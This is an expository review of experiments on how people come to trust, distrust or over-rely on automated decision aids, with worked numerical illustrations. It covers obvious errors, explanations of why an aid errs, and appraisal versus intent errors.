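Study 1 examined students' trust before they had any experience of the aid. Without this baseline, low ratings at the end of a session could have reflected an existing dislike of computers, which Halpin and colleagues had reported in 1973. The Cameron students began with a favourable view, consistent with the earlier finding that students expected the detector to make only about 14 errors in 200 slides.

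Students may have expected the routine to work partly because the laboratory provided it, whatever they thought of machines in general. But the experimenters had also provided the human aid in the earlier experiment, and students expected about 46 errors from it, so trust in the laboratory can't explain the difference between the two aids.

It is less clear what the ratings measured. A student who rated an aid as trustworthy might have been estimating its accuracy, or might just have had no complaint about it yet. Dzindolet and colleagues called for valid and reliable self-report measures of trust, and for research on individual differences.

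Some loss of trust was also to be expected, since the students had predicted so few errors. Losing trust is a mistake only if people lose more than the aid's errors justify. Experimenters can test this only by comparing aids of different quality.

### What Study 2 varied

Study 2 compared students who had a superior aid with students who had an inferior one. The experimenters also varied the feedback students received on performance and whether students could see the aid's answers. Some students never saw those answers, so they could not adopt them slide by slide. Reliance therefore had to be a decision about whose answers should count, as in the coupon experiments.

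In a paper for NATO the same year, the group reported that students relied on the aid appropriately only when they both received continuous feedback that it was superior and did not see its errors.

The students who saw the aid fail fit the idea that visible errors destroy trust. Those who saw no errors and still refused the aid are harder to explain this way, and they show that hiding the aid's errors was not enough to make students rely on it. They should have kept the good opinion of the aid that students held in Study 1 and used its answers. They may have thought even more highly of themselves, or they may have wanted credit for their own work, as some students in the coupon experiments had written.

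Finding out whether students were telling better aids from worse ones requires looking at their choices with both kinds. A student who always prefers his own answers chooses correctly whenever the aid is worse than he is, even if he has learned nothing about it, and one who always defers chooses correctly whenever the aid is better.

Dzindolet and colleagues conclude from the three studies that trust is an important factor in reliance decisions. That is probably right, but feedback on the aid's superiority could change trust and reliance separately. A student who reads that the aid made half as many errors as he did may rate it more highly and also see that relying on it will earn him more. He could then rely on it for the money even if he trusts it no more than before. To show that trust itself affects reliance, an experimenter would have to change students' trust without changing what they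 know about their own and the aid's errors.

### Why the feedback had to be continuous

The students may have needed repeated feedback to correct their view of themselves as much as their view of the aid. In the juror experiments by Sieck and Arkes, overconfident people neglected a helpful equation. Neither outcome feedback, which tells people whether their judgments were right, nor calibration feedback, which tells them how well their confidence matches their accuracy, reduced their overconfidence. In the third experiment, enhanced calibration feedback did reduce it. Participants then relied more on the equation, and their judgments improved.

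The equation was no more accurate in that experiment than in the other two, but people used it more after learning something about themselves. If the Cameron students were similar, two totals at the end of a session may have been too weak a correction, and a reminder after every slide may have been strong enough, provided that nothing else counteracted it.

Feedback can also work when people do see the adviser's answers. *Advice-taking in the Dates task* describes experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which participants briefly saw two boxes of dots and judged which contained more. They rated their confidence, received advice and then gave a final answer and confidence rating. Those who received feedback on their decisions shifted their confidence further toward the advice of the more accurate advisers.

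This seems to contradict Study 2, in which feedback and visible answers together did not produce appropriate reliance, but the measures were very different. Participants in the dots task could move a little toward good advice on each trial, while Cameron students had to give up all of their own answers or none.

### How an obvious error does its damage

The researchers' explanation of the distrust starts with an easy slide, such as one showing a soldier in front of bare ground. The student sees him at once, answers "present" and marks "highly confident". When the aid then answers "absent", the student knows without being told that the aid is wrong.

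Missing a soldier in plain view is an obvious error, and it is particularly damaging if the student expected the aid to be almost perfect. She may reason that an aid that can't find this soldier can hardly be good at finding one behind a bush. She therefore thinks less of the aid on every kind of slide, including the hard ones on which she most needs help. When the aid gets an easy slide right, her opinion of it hardly rises, because she expected it to succeed.

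The weakest part of her reasoning is the step from easy slides to hard ones. It assumes that what is easy for a person is also easy for the machine, which need not be true of a program that detects contrast. A soldier in plain view might match the brightness of the ground behind him, while one who is hard to see among leaves might stand out clearly in the measurements. An aid like that would make some absurd mistakes and still be very useful.

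People may judge one another more leniently than they judge an automated aid because they know how people make mistakes. A fellow student who missed the soldier on the bare ground might have blinked or looked away, and nobody would conclude that he couldn't find soldiers. The Cameron students had no similar explanation for the detector's errors until the experimenters gave them one in Study 3.

The account makes a clear prediction, which researchers tested some years later by changing which slides the aid failed on. But it overlooks the effect of disagreements on slides where the student can't be sure who is right. A student can reliably tell whether the aid is right on an easy slide, but most disagreements in a session occur on the less certain ones, and these can also lower the student's trust in the aid.

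### How a better aid comes to look worse

In the earlier example, the student is wrong on 40 of 200 slides and the aid is wrong on 20, with unrelated errors, so they disagree on 52 slides. If she is sure of every answer, she will blame the aid for all 52 disagreements and think it is right 74 percent of the time, when it is actually right 90 percent of the time and she is right 80 percent.

Few students can have been as sure as that, but a much smaller misjudgment would do. Without feedback, the student can observe how often she and the aid disagree, and she has some idea of how often she is wrong herself. If p is her error rate and q is the aid's, then:

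share of slides on which they disagree = p + q − 2pq

They disagree on 26 percent of the slides, so the error rate that she should infer for the aid is:

q = (0.26 − p) / (1 − 2p)

Her conclusion depends heavily on the value of p that she puts in:

| Errors the student thinks she made | Errors she should infer for the aid |
|---|---|
| 40 (the true number) | 20 |
| 30 | about 31 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 52 |

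If the student estimates her own errors correctly, she also estimates the aid's correctly. If she believes she made 30 errors, she will conclude that the aid did slightly worse than she did. If she believes she made 20, she will swap the two records. Overestimating her own accuracy by only five percentage points is enough to make a clearly superior aid look inferior, because she attributes to the aid every error of her own that she doesn't recognize.

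A student who is sure of every answer would underestimate how much better one aid is than another. Even a perfect aid would contradict her on the 40 slides she got wrong, and she would count those as 40 errors, nearly three times as many as students expected of the detector before they began. If an inferior aid made 60 errors, she would count 76. She would still rank the two aids correctly, but she would see a difference of 36 errors instead of 60.

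So miscounted disagreements can explain why students trusted good aids too little, but not why they would trust a good aid no more than a bad one. If students rated superior and inferior aids equally low, something else must have contributed, such as a strong reaction to a few memorable failures.

### A student who makes no mistake about any slide

The student in the last example overrates herself. A more careful student could reach the same conclusion about the aid without doing so, by going only on the slides where she is sure of what she saw. Suppose that half of the 200 slides are easy and half are hard, and that the aid, which doesn't see as people do, fails equally often on both:

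| Slides | Student's errors | Aid's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 2 | 10 |
| 100 hard | 38 | 10 |
| All 200 | 40 | 20 |

On the easy slides, a student notices nearly all of the aid's ten errors and correctly concludes that she is better at these than the aid. On the hard slides, the aid makes about a quarter as many errors as she does, but she can't know that because, when they disagree, she is unsure what she saw and can't tell which of them is right. The only comparisons she can check are therefore ones that favour her.

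The student goes wrong only if she assumes that the hard slides would turn out like the easy ones. She has not exaggerated her ability or blamed the aid for her own mistakes. This version of the obvious-error account is in some ways more worrying than one that depends on vanity, because a modest and attentive person would be just as prone to making that assumption.

The student would do best to keep her own answers on the easy slides and use the aid's on the hard ones, which would leave about 12 errors. If the experimenters only let her choose between all of her own answers, with 40 errors, and all of the aid's, with 20, she may be right that the aid can't be trusted with easy slides and still end up with more errors by refusing it.

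### What students missed when the answers were hidden

Study 2 varied whether students could see the aid's answers. Hiding them concealed the aid's correct answers as well as its errors. In the 200-slide example, a student who sees the answers and learns which were correct will find 16 slides on which the aid was wrong and she was right, and 36 on which the aid was right and she was wrong. Hiding the answers therefore removes more evidence in the aid's favour than against it.

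If students weighed the aid's errors and corrections equally, those who saw the answers should have been more impressed by it. They were less impressed, which suggests either that students gave much more weight to the aid's errors than to its corrections, or that they disliked being contradicted, regardless of who was right.

The information students lost also depends on the form of the feedback. If running totals of both their own and the aid's errors appeared after every slide, students could work out everything the experimenters had withheld, because there were only two possible answers. For example, if a student answered "absent" and only the aid's total went up, she would know that there was no soldier and that the aid had answered "present".

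If the feedback took that form, students with hidden answers had the same information as students with visible ones, except that they didn't see the aid's answer of "absent" just after seeing a soldier themselves. Trust would then have fallen because the visible errors were more vivid. Few students would bother to work out the aid's answers from two changing numbers, and an error that appears as a 7 turning into an 8 is easy to dismiss. If the feedback was less detailed, students with hidden answers would have known less about the aid, and the same result could reflect their lack of evidence.

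An experimenter could separate these possibilities by showing one group the aid's answers only on the hard slides and another group its answers only on the easy ones, with the same totals for everyone. If obvious errors cause the distrust, the group that sees the answers on the easy slides should refuse the aid more often. If students simply dislike being contradicted, the other group should refuse it more often, since most disagreements occur on the hard slides.

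### How few errors would be enough

Study 2 can show that a session of watching errors lowers reliance, but not how many errors it takes. In the example with easy and hard slides, a student would catch about ten obvious errors by the end of the session. The student might have lost trust in the aid after the first error or gradually over all ten, and a rating or choice made at the end would look the same either way.

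*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also criticizes most research on trust in automation for relying on questionnaires at the end of an experiment. Its experiment tracked trust as people used an aid. Seventy-five participants viewed a series of images, then completed 40 trials in which they had to choose between an image they had seen and a distractor. They answered alone, received the aid's recommendation and then answered again. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

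Over a long session, trust depends heavily on how much more a failure counts than a success. Suppose each success raises trust by one point and each failure lowers it by some larger number. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time has nine successes for every failure, so trust would decline only if each failure lowered it by more than nine points. But a student who counts every disagreement as a failure sees 148 successes and 52 failures, so her trust would decline if each failure lowered it by more than about 2.8 points.

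If students expected the aid to be nearly perfect, even a single error could be enough to make them distrust it. Suppose a student is 95 percent sure that the aid works properly, in which case it fails on one easy slide in a hundred. The only alternative she considers is that it is defective and fails on one in five. If the aid gets the very first easy slide wrong, her confidence that it works should drop to just under 50 percent, because a defective aid is 20 times as likely to make that error. It would then take about 14 correct answers on easy slides to bring her confidence back to 95 percent.

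This student reasons correctly from her assumptions but reaches the wrong conclusion. An aid that fails on one easy slide in ten gives her about nine correct answers for each error. That is too few to restore the confidence she loses with each one, so by the end of the session she will be almost certain that the aid is defective. She never considered that an aid might make some silly mistakes and still outperform her. If the perfect automation schema works this way, the fault lies in having only two categories for machines, and a strong reaction to the first error follows from that.

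The numbers in this example are invented, and a student with a less rigid idea of automation would need many more errors to change her mind. To find out what real students do, researchers would have to stop some after one obvious error, others after three and others after ten, or ask for a trust rating after every slide. The second method is easier, but asking about trust 200 times might make students watch for errors they would otherwise have ignored.

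### Whether the students were being unreasonable

Students without feedback made a fairly reasonable mistake when they distrusted an aid that was more accurate than they were. They could not check their answers, and a slight overestimate of their own accuracy was enough to make them rank themselves above the aid. The aid's obvious errors were also real, and students who gave weight to them were using the best evidence they had.

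Students with continuous feedback had less excuse for rejecting the aid. If they could see that it was ahead, the foolishness of its errors didn't matter for the reward. When all the answers were already in, as in the coupon experiments, a student who only wanted the money just had to compare the aid's total with their own. They didn't need to predict how the aid would do on new photographs or understand why it had failed on the old ones.

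Outside the laboratory, the totals would be a weaker guide to whether to rely on the device. A gunner has to decide about the next target, which may differ from every target in the device's record. If he has seen it miss something obvious and doesn't know why, he can't tell whether the same fault will affect the next one. Some caution after an unexplained error therefore makes sense for him, and students may have brought the same habit to a task where it could only lose them money.

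## 2003: explaining why the aid errs restored reliance, deserved or not

A gunner who knows why his device missed an obvious target can at least check whether the same cause is present now. In Study 3, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who knew why the contrast detector might err trusted it and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted."

Such an explanation need only be a sentence or two long. An experimenter might say that the detector scans for shapes like a person's and that a tree's shadow sometimes has such a shape. Students in the earlier experiments already knew that the detector scanned for contrasts and that it was not perfect, and the explanation connected those two facts.

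*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, summarises the 2003 paper's three studies together. Students rated their trust in the aid before and after viewing 200 slides, and they relied on it more when they had an explanation for its errors.

"Restored" is a slightly loose word for this result, because the explanation may have come before the errors. The researchers' phrase "why the aid might err" suggests a warning in advance, which could only keep trust from falling rather than repair it. If so, students who received the explanation may never have lost trust as the others did.

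Without an explanation, students generally distrusted the detector, which protected those with inferior aids. The explanation led students to rely on the detector more, which helped those with superior aids but hurt those with inferior ones. In the researchers' terms, it reduced disuse and increased misuse. Whether the students were better off overall depends on the size of each change.

### How an explanation can hide a bad aid

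In the earlier example, a single early error nearly halved a student's confidence in her aid, because she thought a working aid would fail on only one easy slide in a hundred.

Suppose an explanation now persuades her that even a working aid fails on one easy slide in ten, compared with one in five for a defective aid. Her starting odds are still 19 to 1 that the aid works, but an error is only twice as likely to come from a defective aid:

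19 × (0.10 / 0.20) = 9.5

At odds of 9.5 to 1, she is still about 90 percent sure after the error. If her aid does fail on one easy slide in ten and outperforms her overall, the explanation has kept her from a bad decision.

But the same explanation makes a defective aid harder to recognise. Before hearing it, she would typically need about 7 easy slides to conclude that a defective aid was as likely to be broken as working. After hearing it, she would need about 66, so she would trust the defective aid for most of a session with 100 easy slides.

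The figures are invented, but they show how one change in a student's expectations could restore her reliance whether or not the aid deserved it. She forgives errors because she now expects them even from a good aid, but a bad aid's errors look the same. The experimenters could reduce undeserved reliance by telling students how often a good aid errs as well as why. If she knew that shadows should mislead a good detector on at most one easy slide in ten, she could count the aid's failures and become suspicious when there were too many.

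### Why students may have forgiven the errors

Students might have relied on the aid more simply because they expected it to fail sometimes. Riley reported in 1994 that people relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. But a general warning doesn't seem to be enough, because students in the earlier experiments knew the detector was imperfect and many still refused it. They may have assumed that an imperfect detector would miss only soldiers who were hard to see. A useful warning might have to mention that some errors would look silly.

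The explanation may also have led students to expect errors only in certain conditions. If tree shadows mislead the detector, a student has no reason to doubt it on open ground. Some evidence suggests that people limit their distrust in this way. In the simulated pasteurization plant, a fault in one automatic controller didn't lower operators' trust in other controllers that worked independently of it. Muir and Moray also found that a small fault with unpredictable results could damage trust more than a large but constant one, which suggests that people don't react only to the size of the error.

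A tree shadow that resembles a man explains why the detector would report a soldier who isn't there, but not why it would miss one standing in front of bare ground. A student who took the explanation literally would forgive the false alarms but not the misses. If she forgave both, she was probably responding to something less specific, such as a feeling that the errors had some sensible cause.

The explanation may also have restored reliance by seeming honest. People may trust an adviser who admits a weakness, although here the admission came from the experimenters rather than the aid. Cooperative students may also have taken the explanation as a hint that they should use the aid, because the people in charge were excusing its mistakes.

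The last possible reason is that an explanation makes an aid sound more sophisticated. Liang (2022) observes that algorithms typically come with descriptions, for instance of the statistics behind them, that help convey why people can trust their recommendations. A student could be impressed by such a description without learning anything about how well the aid works. Similarly, Ockerman found in 1999 that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

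### Experiments that could tell the reasons apart

The reasons should affect trust at different times. If students admire the aid's sophistication or the experimenters' candour, their trust should rise as soon as they hear the explanation. Expecting errors or knowing their cause should make little difference until the aid fails. This knowledge might even lower trust at first, because students who had expected 14 errors in 200 would learn that the detector had a weakness.

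Researchers could ask students to rate their trust in the aid after hearing the explanation but before seeing the first slide, and compare those ratings with ratings from students who had heard no explanation. If the two groups' ratings were equal at first and differed only after the aid made errors, sophistication and honesty would be poor explanations of the difference.

Different messages would help to separate the reasons further:

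| Message before the slides | Warns of errors | Gives a cause | Sounds technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid scans photographs for soldiers | No | No | No |
| It will sometimes make mistakes that look silly | Yes | No | No |
| It will sometimes make such mistakes because of tree shadows | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| A paragraph about edges and brightness, with no mention of errors | No | No | Yes |

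If the plain warning worked as well as the warning with a cause, expecting the errors would be enough for students to rely on the aid. If the technical paragraph worked as well as either, the content of the explanation would hardly matter, and a company could win people's trust with any description that sounded clever enough.

To test directly whether the limited cause matters, the experimenters could tell all the students about tree shadows and then vary where the aid fails. Some students would see it fail only on slides with shadows, and others would see it fail equally often on slides without them. Students who had understood the cause should lose more trust in the second case, while those who merely expected some errors should react about the same to both.

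The effect of honesty is harder to isolate, since admitting a weakness also warns students about it. Experimenters could admit a weakness unrelated to the task, such as the detector being slow to start. This would show honesty without preparing students for missed soldiers. If reliance still rose, students would probably be responding to the admission itself or to the attention the experimenters gave the aid.

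### Knowing why an aid errs and knowing when

A student can understand why a detector makes errors and still be unable to recognise one. To use the explanation that the program confuses some shadows with people, she needs to know whether the photograph she has just seen contained a misleading shadow. That is hard to judge from a view lasting three quarters of a second, especially if she was looking for a soldier at the time.

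Suppose she can do it, and that the errors fall as follows. These figures are invented too.

| | Errors on 40 slides with tree shadows | Errors on 160 other slides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Superior aid | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Inferior aid | 30 | 50 | 80 |

With the superior aid, she should keep her own answers on the slides with shadows and use the aid's on the rest. This leaves 13 errors, fewer than either would make alone. But if she follows the same plan with the inferior aid, she will make 58 errors instead of 40, because that aid is worse than she is even on slides without shadows.

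So even an explanation that identifies the risky slides can cause misuse, because she may assume the aid is reliable on the rest. She also needs to know how good the aid is on the slides that seem safe.

If students in Study 3 again had to choose between all of their own answers and all of the aid's, they could not have used such knowledge anyway.

Some other experiments gave people information about individual cases. Mueller and colleagues describe one by Kulesza, Burnett and others in 2011, in which 48 university students checked how a program had sorted messages by topic. The researchers had trained the program to be right 85 percent of the time. Depending on the trial, students could see how confident the program was, how similar the message was to the program's training messages, how many relevant words the message contained, or none of these. Students found significantly more of the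 program's mistakes when they could see its confidence.

A confidence figure showed these students where to look, which they needed more than a theory of how the program worked, though it doesn't explain what caused an error. Its usefulness depends on the program assigning lower confidence to its wrong answers. If the contrast detector assigned high confidence to a shadow it mistook for a soldier, displaying that confidence would make the mistake more persuasive.

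More information about how a program works can also make it harder for people to correct its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which 1,250 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The researchers varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see how much each one counted. Presenting more data made it harder for participants to notice unusual apartments and correct the model's bad predictions. They were better at correcting them when the researchers pointed out what was unusual about the apartment.

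This task was very different from finding soldiers, and the researchers did not provide explanations as such. The comparison is still helpful because participants needed to recognise a case the model would handle badly. Details about the model took up some of their attention, whereas a remark about the apartment showed them what to look at. A warning beside a photograph, saying that a tree shadow might have misled the detector, would be closer to that remark than a general explanation at the start of the session would be.

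To test whether students have learned when an aid errs, researchers can show them new slides and ask them to predict the aid's answers, rather than ask about trust. Mueller and colleagues consider such prediction tasks promising for studying how people understand AI systems. If a student trusts the detector more after an explanation but predicts its errors no better, she has become more willing to use it but no better at judging when she should.

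### What happens when reliance rises on every aid

Consider a student who makes 40 errors in 200 slides and must choose between her own answers and an aid's. A superior aid makes 20 errors and an inferior one makes 80. If r is the probability that she chooses the aid, then:

expected errors = r × (aid's errors) + (1 − r) × (student's errors)

Suppose she chooses either aid 20 percent of the time without an explanation and 60 percent of the time with one. These figures are also invented.

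| Aid | Expected errors without explanation | Expected errors with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior (20 errors) | 36 | 28 | 8 fewer |
| Inferior (80 errors) | 48 | 64 | 16 more |

The explanation reduces errors by 22 percent with the superior aid but increases them by a third with the inferior one. A researcher who tested only one aid could therefore recommend the explanation or warn against it, depending on which aid they tested.

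Whether it helps overall depends on how common superior aids are. If p is the share of aids that are superior, the explanation reduces the average number of errors only when:

8p > 16(1 − p)

Explaining why the aid errs would reduce average errors only if more than two thirds of the aids were superior. If half were superior, the explanation would raise average errors from 42 to 46. People who refused every aid would average 40.

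A more persuasive explanation wouldn't lower the two-thirds threshold if it raised reliance on both aids by the same amount, because the benefit and the harm would grow in proportion. The threshold is high because the inferior aid makes 40 more errors than the student, while the superior aid makes only 20 fewer. If the inferior aid made 60 errors instead of 80, the benefit and harm would cancel out when half the aids were superior.

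An explanation could do better if it raised reliance on the superior aid more than on the inferior one. If the two aids were equally common, reliance on the superior aid would have to rise more than twice as much to reduce the average number of errors. For example, if reliance rose from 20 to 60 percent on the superior aid but only from 20 to 35 percent on the inferior one, the student would make 8 fewer errors with the superior aid and 6 more with the inferior one. The explanation would reduce errors overall, even though it also led her to use the inferior aid more often.

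An explanation that raises reliance on every aid could still be worthwhile if nearly all the aids people use outperform them. That may be the case, because armies and hospitals usually try to buy devices that do better than the people who will use them. But a device that did well in testing may do badly in different terrain or weather, and its users would have heard the same reassuring explanation.

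The same aid may also be more accurate than one person and less accurate than another. Suppose it makes 50 errors, one student makes 60, and another makes 40. If the explanation raises both students' reliance by 40 percentage points, the weaker student makes an average of 4 fewer errors and the stronger one makes 4 more. So a designer can't tell who should rely on the aid just by knowing its exact accuracy.

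### Why higher trust does not show better calibration

An explanation can be very useful without changing average trust. For example, students might initially rate both a superior and an inferior aid at 3 on a seven-point scale. One explanation might raise both ratings to 5, while a different one might raise the superior aid's rating to 5 and lower the inferior aid's to 1, leaving the average at 3.

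The average rises by two points in the first case and doesn't change in the second. A researcher who measured only the average would prefer the first explanation, even though it taught students nothing about which aid was better. In Lee and See's terms, the students' trust gained resolution only in the second case, where it came to reflect the difference between the aids.

The Cameron result is a reason not to treat trust as the goal. Mueller and colleagues write that persuasion should come only from understanding how a system works and what mistakes it can make. The students in Study 3 did not understand the aid well enough to avoid relying on a bad one.

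Researchers therefore have to test an explanation with both good and bad aids, and compare each result with the same aid when it gives no explanation. They should also count the errors that the person and the aid make together, since changes in trust or reliance may not show whether the explanation helped. Mueller and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the combined performance of person and machine.

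With four equal groups, researchers would need about four times as many students to detect a difference between the increases in reliance on good and bad aids as they would to detect an average increase of the same size. A small experiment could easily show that an explanation raises reliance and still miss a real difference between the two increases. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that students had treated the aids alike.

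## 2006 to 2009: which errors do the damage, and when refusal is not distrust

Dzindolet and colleagues had blamed their students' distrust on errors the students found obvious, but they had not varied which slides the aid failed on. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson varied whether an automated aid failed on easy or difficult trials of a target-search task. They wanted to know whether errors on easy trials would reduce trust more than errors on difficult ones when the aid's overall reliability was the same.

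In their first experiment, one group's aid missed targets on easy trials and the other group's aid missed them on difficult trials. In the second, the researchers also varied the type of error. One group's aid erred only on difficult trials, while two other groups had aids that also made errors on easy trials, either misses or false alarms.

In both experiments, participants whose aid made easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. In the first experiment, this aid missed no targets on the difficult trials, so participants rejected its advice where they had most to gain from it.

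Misses and false alarms had similar effects. If participants had learned something specific from the errors, misses should have made them doubt the aid's "absent" responses, and false alarms should have made them doubt its "present" responses. Instead, they seem to have concluded that the aid was generally poor. The obvious-error account describes this generalization, in which people judge the aid on hard slides by its errors on easy ones.

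### Whether easy errors are worse or only easier to see

An aid that fails on easy slides also contradicts the participant more often. Take the student from the earlier examples, who answers without looking at the aid and makes 2 errors on 100 easy slides and 38 on 100 hard ones. Give her one of two aids, each of which makes 20 errors in all:

| Where the aid makes its 20 errors | Disagreements on easy slides | Disagreements on hard slides | Total |
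|---|---|---|---|
| Only on easy slides | about 21 | 38 | about 59 |
| Only on hard slides | 2 | about 43 | about 45 |

When the aid errs on a hard slide, the student often makes the same mistake and doesn't notice the error. A student who only counted disagreements would therefore think less of the aid that errs on easy slides, even if she gave no extra weight to easy errors.

That could explain the lower trust, but not what participants did on the difficult trials. If everyone had ignored their aid, those with the easy-error aid should have disagreed with it slightly less often on these trials than the other group did with theirs, 38 times compared with 43. They disagreed more often, so they must have been following less of its advice.

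Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that an easy error does more damage than a hard one, even when the person notices the hard one, at least to what people believe about the system. In their laboratory experiments, people treated an AI system's failures on tasks that humans find easy, and its successes on tasks that humans find difficult, as highly informative about its overall performance. This distorted their beliefs and could lead them to make poor choices about using the system.

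People who reason this way should also be impressed when an aid finds a well-hidden soldier, but the Cameron students got no feedback, so they could not confirm that the aid had found one.

A larger experiment gives less support to the idea that errors on easy tasks reduce reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth.

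The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids depended much less on whether the errors were on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents), and a gap like that would arise by chance about one time in six.

Everyone in this experiment knew which attempts had failed and saw the percentage of errors before bidding, so hard errors were as visible as easy ones. That isn't the case when a person has only glimpsed a photograph and has to rely on memory. Part of the damage in the earlier experiments may have occurred because people notice easy errors more readily, and making every error visible would remove that part.

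The average bid could also hide some learning. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less on those and more on complex ones, and so average the same as someone who had seen the opposite pattern. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson looked at the difficult trials separately, which better tests whether distrust spreads from easy cases to hard ones.

Anthis and colleagues also asked participants before and after the task how useful they expected AI to be. Easy errors made a significant difference to these answers, though not to bids overall. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while people who did so more often showed no such difference. Students in 2006 may have resembled the first group, since they had presumably heard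 little about computers that fail at simple things and succeed at difficult ones, but this is speculation.

Errors on hard problems can reduce trust when people learn the outcome. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had participants use advice from an imperfect aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. The researchers expected participants to rely on the aid more when the problem was hard. Participants instead followed it less, which the researchers attribute to the aid's lower reliability on hard problems and the resulting loss of trust.

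The 2006 experiments are good evidence that obvious errors undermine an aid on the cases where people most need it. They are less informative about why. Distrust could not explain every refusal, because many of the students who refused the contrast detector had just read that it made half as many errors as they did.

### Appraisal errors and intent errors

Beck and colleagues had named these refusals in their 2002 chapter. A person who misjudges how good the automated or manual option is makes an "appraisal error". A person who knows which option has the better expected outcome but chooses the other makes an "action error", which the group called an "intent error" in later papers.

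Suppose two students each made 40 errors and had an aid that made 20. One of them, Ann, gets no feedback. She remembers that the aid missed a soldier on bare ground, guesses that it made about 50 errors, and asks to be paid for her own answers. This is an appraisal error, and she would presumably change her mind if she saw and believed the totals.

Ben reads the totals and believes them. He expects the aid's answers to earn him an extra fifty cents, but he'd rather be paid for his own work, so he makes the same choice as Ann. Showing him the totals again, giving him a better aid or explaining the aid's mistakes wouldn't change his choice.

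Whether Ben made an error is debatable, because he gave up fifty cents for something he valued more. The term makes better sense in the settings the Army cared about, where a soldier's pride may harm someone else. In the coupon experiments, "error" only means a choice that would not earn the most on average.

The two kinds of error can also cancel each other. Suppose Ben's aid were worse than he was, but he thought it was better. If he disregarded that judgment because he preferred his own work, he would make the choice that earned more. An observer would record a good decision and miss both errors.

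### Feedback combined with scenario training

In *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007), Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tried to control appraisal errors with performance feedback and intent errors with a procedure called scenario training in a target-detection task. Disuse fell to 29 percent when participants received both the feedback and the training.

In the earlier coupon experiment, 81 percent of students refused a superior aid after feedback alone. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what the training added. But the gap is large, and it fits the idea that many of the earlier students understood the totals well enough and had other reasons for keeping their own answers.

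A little algebra shows why the two measures might work much better together than separately. Let b be the share of participants who believe that a superior aid is superior, and i the share of those believers who refuse it anyway. If everyone who thinks the aid is worse also refuses it, then:

disuse = (1 − b) + b × i

The first term counts the appraisal errors and the second the intent errors. Suppose that 30 percent of participants recognise the better aid without help and that 70 percent of those refuse it. Suppose also that feedback convinces everyone, and that training lowers i from 70 to 29 percent. Apart from the 29 percent, these figures are invented:

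| Condition | Believe the aid is better (b) | Refuse it anyway (i) | Disuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 percent | 70 percent | 91 percent |
| Training only | 30 percent | 29 percent | about 79 percent |
| Feedback only | 100 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Both | 100 percent | 29 percent | 29 percent |

Training alone lowers disuse by 12 points and feedback alone by 21, but together they lower it by 62. People have to know which option is better and also be willing to use it. A researcher who tested only one of the measures could easily dismiss it as weak.

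The remaining 29 percent may not all be intent errors. If one participant in ten refused the aid because they disbelieved the feedback, only about 21 percent of the others would have to refuse it knowingly to bring the total to 29 percent.

The low rate also does not show whether the training increased misuse. The group's next experiment is easier to interpret because its results include both disuse and misuse.

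### Competing with the machine

Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, use "John Henry effects" for an unwillingness to use automation that comes from competing with it. The name refers to the American folk ballad about a railway worker who races a steam drill with his hammer, wins, and dies of the effort. The researchers expected this unwillingness to grow with a person's investment in doing the task unaided.

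The experimenters told all participants how many errors they and an automated device had made on a target-detection task. "Self-reliant" participants then chose between relying on their own performance and relying on the device. "Other-reliant" participants chose between the device and another person, so their own record was not at stake. Self-reliance increased disuse of the device and decreased misuse.

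When their own work was at stake, people moved away from the device whether it was better or worse than they were. This improved their choices when the device was inferior and worsened them when it was superior. If having their own work at stake had confused them about the error counts, they should have made more mistakes in both cases. The pattern looks like a preference for one's own performance rather than a failure to understand the numbers. People may still have doubted the numbers somewhat, since an unflattering report may be easier to disbelieve when it is about oneself than when it is about a stranger.

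It is less clear that the preference has anything to do with competing against a machine. Suppose that each option has some appeal apart from its accuracy, and call this appeal S for one's own work, P for another person's and M for the machine's. With the same error counts, the two groups' leanings towards the human option are:

self-reliant: S − M

other-reliant: P − M

The difference between the groups is S − P. M cancels out, so participants' feelings about machines don't affect the comparison. On this simple model, the experiment shows that people favour their own work over a stranger's, which can reasonably be called personal investment, but it can't show that they were competing with the device.

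Part of the difference may come from the other-reliant participants. In the earlier coupon experiments, students were much more reluctant to be paid for another student's answers than for a computer's. If the other-reliant participants felt the same reluctance, they would have favoured the device and so shown less disuse and more misuse, even with no rivalry in the self-reliant group.

A third group, choosing between their own performance and another person's, would help. If they refused a superior person as often as the self-reliant participants refused a superior device, wanting credit for one's own work would be enough to explain the refusals. If they refused the person less often, the John Henry explanation would have more support. The reluctance to take credit for another person's work complicates this comparison too, but it should make people refuse the person more often, so a lower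 refusal rate would be hard to explain without some resistance to machines.

### An aid that made no errors

Cornelius wrote *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (2015), a thesis on intent errors, under Hall Beck's supervision. It therefore belongs with this group's work and not with recent research on AI, although Appalachian State University posted it in its online repository in August 2025.

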